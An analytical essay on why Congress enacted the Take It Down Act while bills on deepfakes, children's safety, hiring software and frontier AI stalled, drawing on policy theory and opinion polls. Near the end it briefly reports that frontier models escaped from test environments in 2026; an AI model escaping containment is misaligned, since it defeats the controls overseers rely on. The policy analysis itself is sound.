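By early December 2026 Congress had enacted a law on sexual deepfakes and the House had passed a package on children's online safety, while bills on fraud, hiring software and catastrophic risk had not reached a floor vote. A harm may be easier to address if its victims are identifiable and sympathetic, the wrongdoer is obvious, and lawmakers can extend an existing legal category to cover it. A bill may have a better chance if it places little burden on powerful companies, appeals to both parties and gives the work to an existing agency. Alternatively, whether it passes may depend mostly on the few leaders who decide what reaches the floor.

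### Attention and cost

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people involved in health and transportation policy in Washington. He described three mostly independent processes. People come to see some condition as a problem, specialists develop proposals, and elections and shifts in public mood change what politicians will support. When the three line up, a "policy window" opens, and advocates with a proposal ready can push it through before the window closes.

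The Take It Down Act fits this account well. The school cases in Texas and New Jersey supplied the problem, the law professor Mary Anne Franks had drafted a model criminal law in 2013, and the First Lady's interest changed the politics. The DEFIANCE Act had its own window in January 2026, when the Senate passed it about two weeks after Grok's images began to spread, but the House did not act on it before attention moved elsewhere.

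But almost any success fits the account afterwards, because one can always say that a window must have been open. The account is also weak at explaining long periods without change. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) discusses an alternative from 1993, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's idea of "policy monopolies", which are stable arrangements that control both how people define an issue and who gets to deal with it. Section 230 arguably supported such a monopoly. For two decades Congress mostly treated a harmful post as the responsibility of the person who wrote it, until FOSTA made an exception in 2018.

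Kingdon thought that problems often need a push from a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience. Birkland (2018) argues that this was too broad. He defines a "focusing event" more narrowly, as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does visible harm to a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why some of them change policy. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989, then passed a law within a year and a half.

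The forgeries of Taylor Swift and the Grok episode both meet this definition. Biased hiring software has produced nothing similar, because it rejects applicants privately, one at a time. The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine fit less well, since most people learned of them months later from lawsuits. Yet they did more than anything else to bring chatbots to Congress's attention, so a parent's testimony can apparently have the same effect as a disaster.

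Attention to a harm does not determine who will fight a bill. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), James Q. Wilson asked who would lose from a policy and who would gain. He had sent students to study regulatory agencies, partly to test the idea that industries "capture" their regulators, a theory he thought was misguided.

When a law imposes costs on a few companies and benefits the whole public, the companies have good reason to organize and each member of the public has very little. Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, gives clean air as the classic example. Congress sometimes passes such laws anyway. Wilson called this "entrepreneurial" politics because somebody has to rouse the public against an organized opponent. When a small group gains and everyone else pays a little, the result is "client" politics, in which the group often gets its way quietly. The traditional example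 is spending on rivers and harbors, which also appears in teaching notes from Stanford GSB (2001). Wilson called it "interest group" politics when the group that gains and the group that pays are both small and organized, and "majoritarian" politics when almost everyone pays and almost everyone gains.

Gustavsson (1980) notes in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* that Wilson was classifying changes in policy, so the relevant cost is the cost a bill would add. The Take It Down Act added fairly little for a company like Meta, which already had staff and software for removing intimate images.

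On this theory, KOSA is entrepreneurial politics, because it would burden a handful of platforms to protect millions of children. The NO FAKES Act is closer to interest group politics, because record companies and actors would gain and platforms would bear the burden. The DEFIANCE Act should be among the easiest bills to pass, because the burden would fall on men who forge nudes, and they have no lobby.

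Blocking state AI laws should also have been easy, because AI companies would have gained a great deal and the harm to everyone else would have been small and hard to see. But this kind of client politics works badly when the public is paying attention, and the 2025 moratorium failed after opponents turned a technical clause in a budget bill into a public argument about children.

### Seven explanations and six measures

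The scores in this table are rough judgments made by someone who already knows how each measure has fared. The fraud column covers the bills that would punish scammers.

| Explanation | Take It Down Act | DEFIANCE Act | Senate's KOSA | Election deepfakes | AI fraud | Biased hiring software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable, sympathetic victims | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Seldom identifiable |
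| Legal category to extend | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Already covers most of it | Yes |
| Clear wrongdoer | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Low cost to powerful companies | Mostly | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Support in both parties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | Little |
| Existing agency or court can apply it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Active support from floor leaders | Yes | Not in the House | Not in the House | No | No | No |
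| Furthest stage in this Congress | Law | Passed the Senate | Senate committee | Introduced | Introduced | Introduced |

**Victims.** Sympathetic victims help a bill get attention but aren't enough to get it through both chambers. The Lost Screen Memorial, an installation of giant smartphones in Los Angeles, displayed images of 50 children who died because of online harm, according to Roll Call. Few victims could be more sympathetic, but KOSA still stalled. Victims of voice-cloning scams are sympathetic too, and Congress has done less for them.

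An existing legal category seems to help Congress most when it has an obvious gap. Lawmakers could describe forged nudes as a variant of leaked nudes, and many adult victims had no clear federal remedy. Voice-cloning scams fit the existing category of fraud, but wire fraud law already covers them, so members gain little by creating another offense. No existing category closely fits frontier models, although some sponsors have borrowed from financial audits and licensing.

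A clear wrongdoer makes an AI harm easier for Congress to address only if lawmakers can define the wrong without also covering a good deal of lawful speech. Someone who fakes a candidate's voice to keep people from voting is as clear a wrongdoer as someone who makes a fake nude image of a real person. But election bills also cover satire and ordinary political exaggeration, which the First Amendment strongly protects, and California's election deepfake law failed in court for that reason. Members of Congress may also be wary of rules that opponents could use against their own campaign ads.

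KOSA is the best evidence that an AI harm is harder for Congress to address when regulation would cost companies more. The bill had 76 Senate cosponsors in June, but the House and Senate disagree over the provision that would burden platforms most. Large platforms also have access to lawmakers that other opponents lack. A Roll Call photo shows Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in the Capitol on 26 March after a meeting in Majority Leader John Thune's office. One meeting does not prove influence, and Thune is a sponsor of KOSA.

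The chatbot bills follow the same pattern. The House passed disclosures and reminders, which cost little, while the ban on AI companions got only as far as the Senate floor calendar. But the expensive provisions are also the ones courts are most likely to strike down, which is the reason House leaders give for avoiding them. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether cost or legal risk drove the House's choices. KOSA passed the Senate easily in 2024 over the industry's objections, so high costs don't always stop a bill from passing a chamber.

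The Senate's 60-vote threshold means a bill almost always needs support from both parties. That support isn't enough, since KOSA and the DEFIANCE Act both have it and neither has become law. Having an existing body to enforce a bill explains almost nothing about which bills pass, because nearly every bill in the table could rely on the FTC, the Justice Department or the courts. It may matter more for frontier models, where the leading bills would have to create a new regulator.

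**Control of the floor.** Cost cannot explain the DEFIANCE Act's slow progress. Riverfront Times notes that the bill would create no liability for platforms. The day after Trump signed the Take It Down Act, Axios (2025) reported that advocates expected the DEFIANCE Act to pass easily. Omny Miranda Martone, whose Sexual Violence Prevention Association helped write the bill, thought the Senate would pass it "very quickly" and the House a few months later. The Senate took almost eight months, and the House has not voted.

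The two acts concern the same harm and have similar support, so they make the most useful comparison available. They differ in who would get the credit. Ocasio-Cortez led a New Hampshire primary poll in July with 22 percent, and she told people wondering about the delay to "ask Jim Jordan", as Wheeler reports.

A rival explanation is that the DEFIANCE Act creates a right to sue, which Republicans often dislike. Cynthia Lummis blocked the bill in June 2024 over fear of lawsuits. Axios (2024) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, complained that "only one member" had stood in the way. But the bill passed the Senate a month later, and no House leader has since publicly objected to its substance.

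Leaders' support is also a somewhat weak explanation, because it comes just before the outcome. Saying that a bill failed because the Speaker did not schedule it does not explain why he did not. Cost to companies, free-speech risk and partisan rivalry probably all affect a bill partly by influencing his decision.

Two explanations therefore hold up fairly well: bills need support from someone who controls the floor, and provisions that burden large companies tend to be dropped as a bill moves through Congress. Sympathetic victims and a gap in an existing law help a bill get attention and a workable text.

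Even this is weak evidence. Many combinations of explanations would fit the table equally well, because it has seven explanations, six measures and only one enacted law. The measures are also not six independent trials, since they went through the same Congress with the same leaders and some of the same sponsors. Only about 2 percent of the bills introduced in recent Congresses became law, so a bill's failure may need no special explanation.

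January will bring a better test of what has held up the DEFIANCE Act. If the new Democratic leaders pass it quickly, rivalry over credit will look like the main obstacle. If they also fail to act on it, the cause is probably the bill itself or the shortage of floor time.

### What voters want regulated

Surveys suggest that Congress is not simply following public opinion. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked the same people about several harms, which few pollsters do. The program, at the University of Maryland, surveyed 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Respondents read a briefing and arguments on both sides before answering.

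| Proposal | Support in March 2024 | Support in summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% |
| Label all publicly shared deepfakes | 83% | 80% |
| Test AI used for decisions such as hiring before release | 81% | 79% |
| Let the government audit such AI once in use | 77% | 78% |
| Make companies disclose how they trained it, on request | 72% | 74% |
| Seek a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% |

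Support in 2025 varied little, from 74 to 80 percent, and Congress has enacted none of these proposals, so strong public support is not enough to get a proposal enacted. The program did not ask about sexual deepfakes or children, so the results can't show whether the public cares more about those. The results also suggest that voters may not be divided by party over biased software. Republicans supported testing AI before it makes important decisions slightly more than Democrats did, by 84 percent to 81, although Democrats lead the main bills on the subject in Congress.

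Voters are just as willing to regulate the most capable models. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21. Only 16 percent would bar states from regulating AI. The institute supports regulation, and its description of the standards mentioned bioweapons, which probably raised support for them. The most striking result is that 86 percent want a guaranteed "off switch", but the question asked people to agree or disagree, a format that tends to attract agreement. The institute also did not tell respondents how the switch would work or what it would cost.

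Other polls have also found majorities, though with a larger gap between the parties. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans. In May, 77 percent of registered voters told Fox News that federal action on AI regulation was extremely or very urgent.

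When the polling company Verasight asked people which industries need significant regulation, AI ranked second, behind pharmaceuticals and well above social media. Yet Congress has spent far more effort on social media. It is easy to tell a pollster that an industry needs regulation, but a parent who has lost a child will come to Washington and sit through a committee meeting. Members probably respond more to the parent, which may be one reason they have focused on social media.

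Opinion could also change once people see what a rule requires them to do. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on 5,119 adults surveyed in February, found that 49 percent use chatbots. A law requiring every chatbot user to show a driver's license first would burden those users as well as companies.

### Narrow laws as a model

Supporters of the DEFIANCE Act see its narrowness as a lesson for other AI laws. Fight for the Future argues that its "specificity" protects online speech from censorship. Ambrose makes a similar argument about chatbots, preferring "targeted safeguards that address documented harms" to bans and age checks. Lawmakers can test a narrow bill against real cases, judges are more likely to uphold it, and groups that usually oppose internet regulation may support it.

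Passing a separate law for each new harm is also slow. The Take It Down Act moved quickly by congressional standards, but it took 19 months from the school cases to the president's signature and 31 months to the start of platforms' duty to remove images. Grok's images spread while platforms were still preparing for that duty. The AI Policy Institute cites an estimate that the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. At the slower rate, a law that took 31 months would apply to systems that can complete tasks about 20 times as long as the systems that prompted it could.

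A broad duty such as KOSA's would adapt better to new products, but it is harder to pass and to defend in court. A reasonable compromise is to combine a narrow prohibition with broad duties to report and investigate. An agency could then learn about a new harm before Congress had to define it.

### Harms that have no victims yet

A more serious objection is that this model begins with a victim. Congress would be poorly prepared for a pandemic if it waited for testimony like that of Elliston Berry's mother. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for risks to human survival, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. The AI Policy Institute summarizes a less extreme version of this argument, in which failures that are manageable today become intolerable once AI systems run critical infrastructure or their own development.

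Some harms are spread too thinly for individual victims to detect. A 52-year-old who gets 80 automated job rejections may have suffered as much as many people who testify before Congress, but she can't tell whether the software treated her unfairly. Only a comparison of thousands of applicants could show that. Victims like her can't use a right to sue or request removal until they know they were harmed, so Congress would first have to require audits that identify them.

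Acting early has its own problem, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, regulators can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become expensive. This is a good reason to begin with testing and incident reports, which produce information, and leave detailed design rules until later.

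Congress has sometimes acted before a disaster reached the United States. In 1962, it tightened drug law after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. American regulators had not approved the drug, but photographs of the victims had appeared in American magazines. The new law required companies to prove that a drug worked before they could sell it.

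Something similar may be happening with frontier models. The announcement of Mythos and the models' escapes from test environments raised Congress's interest in 2026, though neither killed anyone. Congress has only introduced frontier bills so far, but if one passes without a catastrophe, it will be strong evidence that Congress does not need victims to act.

### Do child-safety bills help or hinder wider regulation?

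Because committee time is limited, Ted Cruz's decision to put children first in the summer of 2026 held up other AI legislation. The delay seems to have been short, since by September he was helping to draft a frontier bill. The White House's June offer, which Stan reported, better shows how progress on one AI harm can set back protection from others. The deal would have advanced protections for children and likenesses but hurt people whom state AI laws protect from other harms. Richard Blumenthal had a similar concern when he urged colleagues to prevent the White House from "forming an alliance with Big Tech", as Roll Call reported.

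Concern for children has repeatedly protected state AI laws, including those on other subjects. It helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, which would also have blocked state rules on hiring and insurance. In September 2026, children's advocates, family conservatives and groups that work on catastrophic risk backed the same letter opposing preemption, though few other subjects bring these groups together.

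Some lawmakers work on both chatbots and frontier models. Adam Schiff helped to write the SAFE KIDS Act on chatbots and then introduced the MONITOR Act on frontier models. Josh Hawley and Blumenthal proposed federal testing of advanced models a month before their chatbot bill, the GUARD Act, so their interest in frontier models did not grow out of that bill. Both efforts may come from a general distrust of large technology companies.

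Administrative capacity transfers less well to other AI harms. By handling complaints about nude images, FTC staff learn how platforms respond to removal requests, but not how to tell whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and the leading bills on frontier AI give that job to the Commerce Department. The child-safety coalition has so far been much better at stopping preemption than at getting rules enacted on other issues.

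### Laws made in alarm

Ambrose thinks lawmakers are reusing social media rules that do not suit chatbots, and blames a "legislative reflex" to protect children that every new technology triggers. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026.

In June, Joe Mullin of EFF made a related complaint on Techdirt that House members were moving many proposals in the children's package at once under an expedited procedure, with different age rules for different services. One provision, as Stanciuc describes it, would block disappearing messages for teenagers under 17. Such messages help drug dealers and blackmailers hide evidence, but they also let a 15-year-old say something foolish to a friend without leaving a permanent record. A bill that members cannot amend on the floor is a poor way to settle that tradeoff.

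Congress would probably pass nothing without alarm. The Senate has known about the gap in the law on sexual forgeries since at least 2024, and the chambers' two most productive weeks on the subject each followed a scandal or a visit from somebody famous. If Congress acts only when alarmed, it matters a great deal what bill text is available at that time.

The Take It Down Act allows a small comparison between a long-debated provision and a newer one, both of which alarm helped to pass. The criminal offense followed ten years of argument and drew on Franks's 2013 model law and on state statutes that courts had mostly upheld. The 48-hour removal duty seems to have been a newer response to one family's nine months of waiting. Most of the Act's serious drafting problems are in the removal duty, including the missing protection for news photographs and the confusion over encrypted messages.
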